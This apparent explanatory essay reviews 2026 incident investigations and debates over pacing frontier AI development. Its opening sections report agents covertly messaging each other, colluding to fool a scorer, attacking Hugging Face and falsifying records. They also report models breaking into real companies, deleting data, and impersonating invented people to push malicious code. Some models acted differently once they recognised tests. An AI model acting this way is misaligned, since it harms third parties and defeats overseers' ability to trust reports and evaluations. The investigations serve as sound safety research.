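METR also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects to fool the scoring program. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

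Agents joined in although they recognised the attack was outside their assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. Much of this was needless, because the agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers.

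The investigators used AI tools to read most of the transcripts, though they said these tools were often unreliable. They didn't examine earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some drafting choices, but they stood by their conclusions.

Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident. In every case the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. One model mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, copied its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published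 a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used what it gained to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first blamed the set-up, saying Claude had believed the targets were simulated, but later withdrew that explanation as too confident. Its investigators concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. When researchers replayed the scene with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, cooperation between agents, or goal beyond the assigned task.

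A third set of cases came from the British government's testing. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

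The institute's researchers then tested whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood the situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), they replayed the incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four, the model usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm someone, but it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16. When they added an explicit order not to attack, it obeyed in 22 of 25 runs. Misunderstanding can't explain all of this behaviour. A model can evidently know the right answer to a question about harm and still fail to act on it during a long, difficult task.

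### How good are the sceptics' replies?

*The incidents did little harm.* In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as failures of containment, which ordinary security practice can prevent. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* goes further and suggests that Anthropic was partly showing off. McKerchar is largely right. Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, as the company says, and an alert maintainer stopped the British one. But harm was small partly because the agents were after test scores, and UK AISI says that in several cases they came close to succeeding. It seems unlikely that Anthropic was showing off, since it admitted to deleting a stranger's records.

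Sceptics have a stronger point when they say that the tests were artificial. The testers asked models to hack, switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, and sometimes set impossible tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would misbehave while helping someone with a spreadsheet. They matter more for AI companies themselves, which run powerful unreleased models on hard problems for long periods. In some of the British runs, the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. The Decoder reports that METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

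Newer models have behaved better in tests, but better scores are weaker evidence of better behaviour than they were a year ago, because some models recognise simulations. In Anthropic's simulated replay of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In the British replay, Opus 5.5, which is newer still, never attacked. Some of the improvement is probably real, since Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5's record may partly reflect its awareness of being tested for alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the British replay because it recognised simulations too often.

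The last reply is that people have predicted disaster before. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later and saw no strong evidence of misuse. Developers trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 after the 2023 letter, and no civilisational disaster followed. These cases are a reason to distrust confident predictions of when disaster will come. They are weaker evidence about systems that can do research or break into companies, which no earlier model could do. Anyone who argues that newer systems are different should name in advance the abilities that would make a system dangerous. Otherwise, no amount of safe experience could count against the warning.

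Forecasters have also erred by predicting too little acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate of the overall pace is well above that.

None of the incidents involved a model seeking power for its own sake. They support the premise that developers can't yet make capable agents respect limits, but give much less support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence would turn on everyone. Still, an agent that pursued only a high score could do enormous damage if it were capable enough and ignored every limit on how to get it.

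### What researchers and the public think

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from late 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the average about 16%. They asked others for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Although different people answered the two versions, the higher median for the second suggests that many had no settled number in mind.

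The researchers also said which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". About 35% chose a slower pace, slightly fewer than the 38% who chose a faster one, and 27% chose the current pace. They answered before AI agents could do much on their own, so their views may have changed. About 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority, but people can want that without wanting AI slowed.

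The public is more worried, though the answers depend on the question. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. That question covers job losses and fake videos as much as extinction. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Like the Future of Life Institute's poll, these polls show broad support for caution, but neither Pew nor Gallup asked people whether they would accept a later cure for cancer in return.

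## What would extra time buy, and could slowing down backfire?

Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause didn't explain what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares using them to learn how to prevent such behavior to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers build it badly.

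The British replay of Mythos 5's attack supports his argument. Researchers found a gap between the model's answers about harm and its actions, which they couldn't have found by studying a model too weak to attempt the attack.

### How much time would be enough?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Lifland and his colleagues expect to need many. They don't believe researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research.

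Part of this disagreement is about how low the risk should be. Cutting it from 20% to 5% would be a great reduction, but few people would say that a 5% risk amounts to high confidence. But in November Amodei also wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and Lifland doubts that a year or two could achieve that.

Neither of them specifies how fast research lowers the risk. If researchers removed the same share of the remaining risk each year, they would have to remove about 29% a year to halve it in two years. At 10% a year, halving it would take six and a half years, and cutting it to a tenth would take 22.

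Anthropic's replay of its worst incident is the closest thing to a measurement. The rate of severely harmful actions fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to 30% for two newer models. That is a fast improvement, but it covers only one kind of behaviour, and the newer models knew they were in a simulation. Ordinary work that a model can't mistake for a test would give better evidence. A year or two may achieve a lot if the methods that fix one model keep working on more capable ones, but Lifland's longer estimate is more likely to be right if each new model fails in a way nobody foresaw.

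People could also use the time for politics. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work, which they estimate would gain about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a longer-lasting agreement.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. He bases this rough threshold on the approximately 0.75% of people who die each year and his estimate of a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes. He thinks delay could easily meet this threshold for some years, though maybe not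 for decades.

For example, if the risk starts at 20% and researchers remove a tenth of what remains each year, the first year lowers it by 2 points. The yearly reduction falls below 0.75 points after about nine years and below 0.1 points after about 28. Carlsmith therefore objects to requiring something like a formal proof of safety before work resumes, because other dangers continue during the wait.

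### Work that more researchers can't speed up

A company that wants more safety research can hire people or run more copies of its models. Yudkowsky and Soares think this can't replace time, because much of the work has to be done one step after another.

Soares (2022) illustrates the idea with made-up numbers in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 belong to four problems, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. But if some researchers complete all 900 parallel person-years and bring AGI two years closer in the process, the four problems won't be solved before it arrives.

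Soares puts studying the behaviour of existing models mostly in the first group. The second group includes developing a theory of how minds pursue goals, which might need a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-finished version of the theory.

Some readers objected that engineers can work in parallel, as they do in wartime. Another reader replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve. An objection that is harder to answer is that developers may not need a complete theory if practical methods can align each generation of AI and that generation then helps align the next. This plan fails if AI ever becomes too capable for those methods to align.

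Extra copies of a model are like extra researchers, but a faster model would change Soares's calculation. If it thought ten times as fast as a person, it could do 25 years of thinking in two and a half. Thinking faster wouldn't shorten a training run, and people would still have to check the model's theory. They would also need to trust the model, since, as Carlsmith notes, any AI that does safety research has to be safe itself.

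The economist Philip Trammell examines the same limit in research generally in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). If two teams write the same paper, they have produced only one useful paper, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test each improvement. Copies of one AI model also tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

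These limits apply to capabilities research too. One of Soares's readers asked whether building AGI also has long sequential steps. If such steps limit the gains from adding AI agents equally in both kinds of research, automating both doesn't put safety further behind. If safety work is more sequential, as Soares thinks, automation widens the gap, and only slowing capabilities research can close it.

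Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how far research can be divided. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small model more efficiently, and measuring how much faster they progress. Researchers could run the same experiment on an alignment problem and compare the results.

### When should a pause begin?

Some participants in the 2023 debate wanted a late pause, which Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called "surgical." In his example, if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should pause for 1.9999 years. He cautioned that people may not know how close the danger is or how big a lead they have.

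Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". He distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", in which a developer slows down even though others will overtake it. A company can do either one alone. But if Amodei is right about the size of the leads, a leading American company could gain only a few months by burning its lead, and all the leading American companies together could gain six to twelve months.

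Other premises of the 2023 debate have also changed:

- Most people then thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so a six-month pause would make no difference. Developers now release several models a year.
- *Training was the thing to limit.* The usual plan was to ban models that took more computation to train than GPT-4. AI now does much of the research itself, and a ban on large training runs would not stop that.
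- Nora Belrose thought language models' good behaviour showed that alignment was going fairly well. The break-ins of 2026 make that harder to believe. Her critics feared models that behaved well while hiding different aims, and the investigators haven't found that either.

If current models are as informative as Amodei says, the argument for waiting until researchers have good models to study now favors pausing fairly soon. Bostrom still warns that if a pause comes too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns against waiting too long to slow down. He argues that a driver heading for a cliff shouldn't wait until the edge to brake, even if he knows where it is, because the brakes may work more slowly than he expects.

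Westover's warning matters more when AI is advancing quickly. If progress is about twice as fast as it was, as METR estimates for Anthropic, misjudging when danger begins by six months matters as much as misjudging it by a year used to.

### Fourteen ways to fail

Bostrom favours a short, late pause, but lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause could cause a recession, for example, or exempt the armed forces and so shift AI research towards weapons. Governments might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce it. A campaign that failed could discredit the people who warned of danger, and one that attracted extremists could make sensible debate impossible.

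A reader on LessWrong called most of the items on the list straw men, arguing that many describe pauses that fail, and that a failed pause doesn't show that going faster is safer. The last point is true, but a government can't know in advance that its pause will succeed, and some failed pauses would leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. The reader also says that a successful pause would stop progress in chips and algorithms. No government has proposed a pause that broad, and defining success this way excludes the objections without answering them.

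The reader has a better case on some individual items. Governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without imposing worldwide tyranny. Alexander also thinks a global treaty on AI is much more likely to be ignored than to create a dictatorship. The worry about discredited warnings looks weak too, because three years after companies ignored the 2023 letter, more than a thousand of their employees signed a petition about the pace of AI. But the reader dismisses the danger of a recession too quickly, since investors have put so much money into AI that a halt could make share prices fall sharply.

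### Would stockpiled compute cause a sudden jump?

During a pause, chipmakers could keep producing more and better chips, creating a stock of unused computing power called a *compute overhang*. When the pause ended, developers could use it all at once, and AI might advance in one leap instead of many small steps. If the supply of computing power doubled every year, developers would have four times as much after a two-year pause. That would only bring them to where they would have been without the pause, but the danger is that researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between.

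For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technical progress and found no good example of overhang. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, partly because of the Second World War. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it never quite caught up with the old trend. In the LessWrong discussion of the article, Heninger added the US Navy between the world wars as a possible partial case.

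Heninger suggests that overhang is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people move to other fields, and chipmakers have less reason to improve AI chips if nobody may use them for new models. But few of the technologies he examined had gone through a ban that a government later reversed, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of graphs. An AI developer can also use extra chips much more easily than a car builder can use a jet engine.

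The size of any jump would depend on the rules. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, warned of extraordinarily fast progress after a ban that covered only large training runs and let companies keep improving their chips and algorithms. Moving compute to customers has a similar weakness. In Larsen and Dean's example of their plan, the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. The company would still have good reason to buy chips, and if the limit ended, it could more than triple its research compute by restoring the original split. Rising chip orders during a slowdown would therefore be a warning sign, while falling orders would suggest that Heninger is right.

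Some people have used overhang to argue for going faster now, so that no stockpile of chips builds up. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that racing creates its own stockpile, because once developers finish training a model, they can use the same chips to run many copies of it. They add that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 and then hurried to build far more computing capacity.

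### Would careful developers fall behind?

If a slowdown is voluntary or easy to evade, the most careful developers are the most likely to obey it. Karnofsky feared that loosely written rules would work as an "honor system", in which people who worried about the risks would drop out of AI development and the rest would race ahead. Carlsmith accepts that a company that drops out could put more of its resources into safety research and share the results. But the companies still racing would pose the same danger as before, and they might not use that research.

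There is little direct evidence so far on whether slowing down would backfire. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run is a small test. The worry will look less serious if other leading companies make similar commitments, and more serious if they take Anthropic's customers and staff while it waits.

A slowdown in the leading country would also slow some of its rivals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. The US would therefore lose less of its lead by slowing down, but Chinese companies could still make progress of their own.

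Belrose predicted in 2023 that a pause would also make AI work harder to monitor, because illegal laboratories would rent computers in countries without a pause and the least cautious researchers would work for companies there, perhaps remotely. Evading a pause would be hard at the frontier today because developers need enormous numbers of chips, which, as Carlsmith notes, come from a very specific supply chain. It will become easier as chips and algorithms improve. Alexander thinks people will eventually be able to train advanced AI on a laptop, so even a total stop might last only a few decades. How quickly small clusters of chips match today's largest clusters will be a good guide to how long governments could enforce a pause.

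### Would regulation turn into box-ticking?

Under one popular plan for pacing, a company must make a *safety case* before it deploys a model, arguing that the model won't cause harm or escape control. The company has to stop until it has satisfied outside auditors. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a dangerously capable model, even in theory. He expects auditors to rely on disputed judgements under heavy pressure to say yes, so that companies carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

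Alexander expected the opposite problem. He thinks regulators usually prevent bad things but also prevent many good ones, and he cites American drug approvals and nuclear power. He overlooked the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 when he wrote that the US had had no major nuclear accident since its regulator began work in 1975. But safety rules did make reactors much more expensive to build.

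Westover's fear fits frontier AI better, because engineers know what a safe reactor looks like, but nobody knows what a safe superintelligence looks like. A regulator could also make both mistakes, delaying harmless medical software with paperwork while approving dangerous models that it doesn't know how to test. The clearest evidence against him would be auditors blocking a model that a company badly wanted to deploy. Serious accidents with approved models would support him.

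### Would a pause ever end?

Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that a temporary pause might last indefinitely, citing the bans on above-ground nuclear tests and on various kinds of genetic engineering. Heninger argues that this happens because the people who won a ban are still around when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has become poorer and weaker. An AI winter like the one wolajacy predicts would make it even harder to restart AI development.

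Slowing down could be very harmful. Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could do a lot of good.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development, once paused, would never restart. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it.

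The halt to recombinant DNA experiments, which the 2023 letter cited as a precedent, offers some evidence for both sides. It ended after about a year, but the rules remain stricter than before, even though scientists have since loosened some of the Asilomar guidelines. AI has far more money behind it than that research had, so a permanent ban on AI seems less likely than heavy regulation that outlasts its purpose. Leicht prefers pacing to a pause partly because, under pacing, work never has to restart from a worse position.

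A pause that never ends can't end in a sudden leap, so worries about permanence and overhang shouldn't simply be added together. Barnett answers that a long pause would either collapse suddenly or need increasingly harsh enforcement. Much would depend on how the law was written. If a pause expired unless legislators voted to renew it, its supporters would have to win the argument again each time. Carlsmith would also have the rules specify from the start how developers could earn approval for the next stage. A law with no end date and no such standard would make Barnett's fear much more reasonable.

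## Can dangerous capabilities be slowed while useful ones go ahead?

A pause on AI research would hold back medical tools along with dangerous ones. *Differential development* is meant to avoid this by speeding up protective or beneficial technology relative to dangerous technology. Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002).

Bostrom doubted that a ban could permanently prevent a dangerous technology, because somebody would eventually build it. But people can influence which inventions come first. He wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to slow down biological weapons. If an engineered virus became possible in ten years and a vaccine against it in fifteen, people would be defenceless for five years. If they delayed the virus by three years and brought the vaccine forward by three, the vaccine would arrive a year before the virus, even though both would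 still be invented.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues pointed out in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) that a technology can also reduce risk by replacing a more dangerous one, as wind turbines replace coal plants. Vitalik Buterin and Anthony Aguirre have since applied Bostrom's idea to AI. Buterin concentrates on defences, while Aguirre looks for a safer replacement for the more dangerous kinds of AI.

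### Defensive acceleration

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with the accelerationists that technology has made life far better, but thought its direction mattered as well as its speed. He called his alternative *defensive acceleration*, or "d/acc", which means building technologies that make attack harder, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways to check claims online.

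One of Buterin's examples is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult and helped small communities govern themselves. He would like technology to do the same for everyone. He also distrusts the main alternative, because an authority strong enough to stop all dangerous AI would be dangerous itself.

Air filters and secure software would help against a terrorist or a clumsy AI agent, but a superintelligence might get round them. Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready in time, so his plan may also need a way to slow AI. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that governments should be able, as a last resort, to cut the world's available compute by 90% or more for a year or two.

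### Powerful tools without AGI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that developers should stop short of AGI and build something else. He defines AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he thinks the danger comes from having all three at or above the highest human level. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot can be general but need constant supervision.

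He wants companies to build "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it lacks that combination. People could link several tools into a larger system and oversee it themselves. To stop developers going further, he proposes limits on the compute for training and running models. Developers of systems with all three properties would also have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would be exempt.

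Customers may want agents rather than tools. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts for itself will usually outcompete one that waits for a person to approve each step. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index fit his prediction, since a client wants the finished job. A programmer can also easily turn a chatbot into an agent by adding software that lets it run commands and check the results, so a rule about how companies train models wouldn't be enough.

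### Cybersecurity and the two uses of one model

Buterin and Aguirre both face the objection that the same model can have good and bad uses. Cybersecurity is a hard case because attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw in a piece of software.

A model often can't tell whether it is helping an attacker or a defender. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the hackers had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. A model that refused every such request would be useless to real testers.

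Attack and defence separate once someone has found a flaw, when the attacker writes a program to exploit it and the defender repairs it. AI can help with repairs too. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and repaired 43.

A software patch protects only the people who install it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. If AI lets attackers exploit flaws within hours, delays like that will become much more harmful.

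Buterin's approach does fairly well in this test. Repaired software is defensive, even though a general-purpose model isn't. Software with a mathematical proof that it lacks certain kinds of flaw is also defensive, because the proof holds however clever the attacker becomes. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. For seL4, the small core of an operating system, proving fewer than 10,000 lines of code correct took about 20 person-years. AI has now produced a 17-million-line computer-checked proof in mathematics, so the work required may fall a great deal. A proof still covers only the properties someone thought to specify, and it can't stop an employee from giving a password to an impostor.

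Aguirre's approach does less well, because a program that finds flaws and reports them to its user counts as a tool, and a criminal can use it as easily as a defender can. His limits would have done more to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, where autonomous agents went beyond their assignments with nobody directing them. Tool AI mainly protects people against losing control of AI, and does much less to protect them against other people who misuse it.

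When developers can't separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones, they can still limit who has access to them. In November, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This gives defenders a head start until attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, defenders have about that long to fix their systems.

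Useful and dangerous work are harder to separate in AI research than in cybersecurity. Repairing software is defensive, but a better training method tends to make the next model better at everything, including hacking. Most plans for slowing frontier AI therefore restrict what researchers may do with new models or how much compute they may use.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

During a *waiting period* like the one Amodei proposes, a company may immediately test a new model, sell it and use it for safety work, while its capabilities researchers keep using an older one. Amodei's period would last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend it substantially. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested about nine months, both to slow progress and to delay the point at which a misaligned model might be able to sabotage research or give its successor its own aims.

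The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would add the condition that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model, it shouldn't trust them while the model builds something stronger. He also fears that companies will otherwise keep their best models to themselves. One could reply that a company can isolate a model in its own data centre, but not once the public is using it. The break-ins of 2026 weakened that reply. Patel's rule might still tempt companies to release a model before its safeguards were ready, since the 90 days would start only on release.

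A *compute cap* limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would have the company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check those totals. Work would count as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases are borderline.

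Lifland and colleagues proposed a way round that problem in August. A company would use at least, say, 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. Auditors wouldn't need to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company has little reason to hide capabilities work in research that its rivals can read.

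Safety research could also get more compute from customers' share, without any cut in capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compared the two sources in a model that limits how much service customers can lose. In one case, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also slowed capabilities. This suggests that extra safety work may matter more than delay itself. But Gan had to assume how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, and he limited how long any capability could be delayed, so he didn't test a long slowdown.

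The third method is to *delay a training run*. The main stage of training, called pretraining, takes an enormous number of chips and produces the base for a new generation of models. A company can promise to postpone it and continue smaller experiments. Outsiders can easily understand this promise, but researchers keep finding better methods during the delay and can use them when the run starts.

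Finally, governments could set *limits that lift when a developer shows a model is safe*. Outside assessors would judge each safety case. Amodei's version would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security caught up. Lifland and colleagues describe a numerical limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month, which would give developers a reason to choose a safer method even if it were only a tenth as efficient. A 1% risk every month adds up to about 11% in a year, so this example is less cautious than it sounds.

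Westover argues that safety cases would be the wrong way to slow AI development, even if assessors could reliably predict whether a deployment would cause harm. Someone could still steal a company's methods and use them dangerously elsewhere. Companies might also avoid releasing or testing their models, for fear of giving the assessors a reason to stop them. And rivals would find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now has already given something up.

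### How much time would each method buy?

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI might automate its own development. Lifland used it to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated how long a cap of 15% on capabilities research would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning very fast progress driven by recursive self-improvement.

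| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
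| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% compute cap | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures look smaller than Gould and Bostock's mostly because he measured to earlier milestones. A 14-day wait delays the automation of AI research by about 14 days, an intermediate milestone by 28, and superintelligence by 37. Longer waits show the same pattern.

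A single wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock say is only slightly behind. Suppose each new model makes research 50% faster than the one before. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do the work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days.

But every new model brings another wait, and the losses add up to 80 days after four models, which is longer than any one wait. The loss per wait also grows if progress speeds up. Once a company can train several new models during a 60-day wait, its researchers have to use one that is several generations old.

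Häggström made a simpler estimate of the total delay from the 14-day wait. He assumed six more generations of Claude before it was too late to stop, and no progress during the waits, which gave 84 days. He meant this estimate to be generous, and it is more than twice what Gould and Bostock found.

The six-week training delay hardly matters in Lifland's model because all other research continues. He thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly low. Amodei says smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, while by Lifland's figure it would make up nearly all of it. They may both be right, since Amodei seems to be talking about when Anthropic's next model will arrive and Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous.

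A compute cap set as a fixed share causes one large setback to research. A company like the one in Larsen and Dean's example would go from using 64% of its compute for research to 15%, which cuts research compute to less than a quarter of its old level. If the company's total compute grows by 180% a year, research compute will return to its old level in about 17 months and then keep growing. A wait has little effect at first and more as AI takes over the research, which is why some people want both.

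### What the models assume

Lifland assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he calls a generous assumption. If the wait covered only major releases, companies could keep upgrading the models their researchers already had.

The model also assumes that AI's judgement about which research to pursue improves very quickly. A LessWrong post by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changes part of this assumption. In his version, AI improves at predicting which small experiments will work at full scale at the same rate as in the AI Futures model, but it is much slower to learn whether a good score reflects anything of real value. That one change delays the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, which is far more than the effect of any of the proposed waits. In both versions, compute grows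 at a fixed rate of about 180% a year, whatever happens to AI progress or investment.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start from a different theory. They modelled the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and concluded that it grows in proportion to compute growth. In their model, better software alone cannot produce runaway progress. If they are right, a waiting period would achieve very little and the supply of chips would matter most. METR later found, tentatively, that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, which counts against this model.

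These estimates mean little if companies can get round the rule. A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would combine a compute cap with a waiting period from April 2027, though it leaves the numbers blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but identify a serious loophole, which is that it exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. If the wait lasts several months, a new model below that limit can probably beat the older, larger models researchers would be left with, because methods improve so fast. Companies might also get start-ups to do research for them with models already on sale. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that even a perfectly written waiting period depends on knowing what a company's chips are doing, because the company could run the forbidden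 model on chips that nobody monitors.

### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic has gone further than a single delayed training run. On 30 November Amodei announced several steps, which Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists:

- The six-week delay to pretraining will be extended if Amodei isn't satisfied by January with progress on safety and security.
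- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for capabilities research. Amodei calls this an experiment.
- More than 100 technical staff are moving from work on capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens who moved earlier.
- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited its own use of one frontier model while it did more tests.

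The company has not adopted a 60-day wait or a cap on research compute. Lifland's estimates cover only the first two steps. Moving so many people may slow capabilities more than the training delay does, but nobody has published an estimate.

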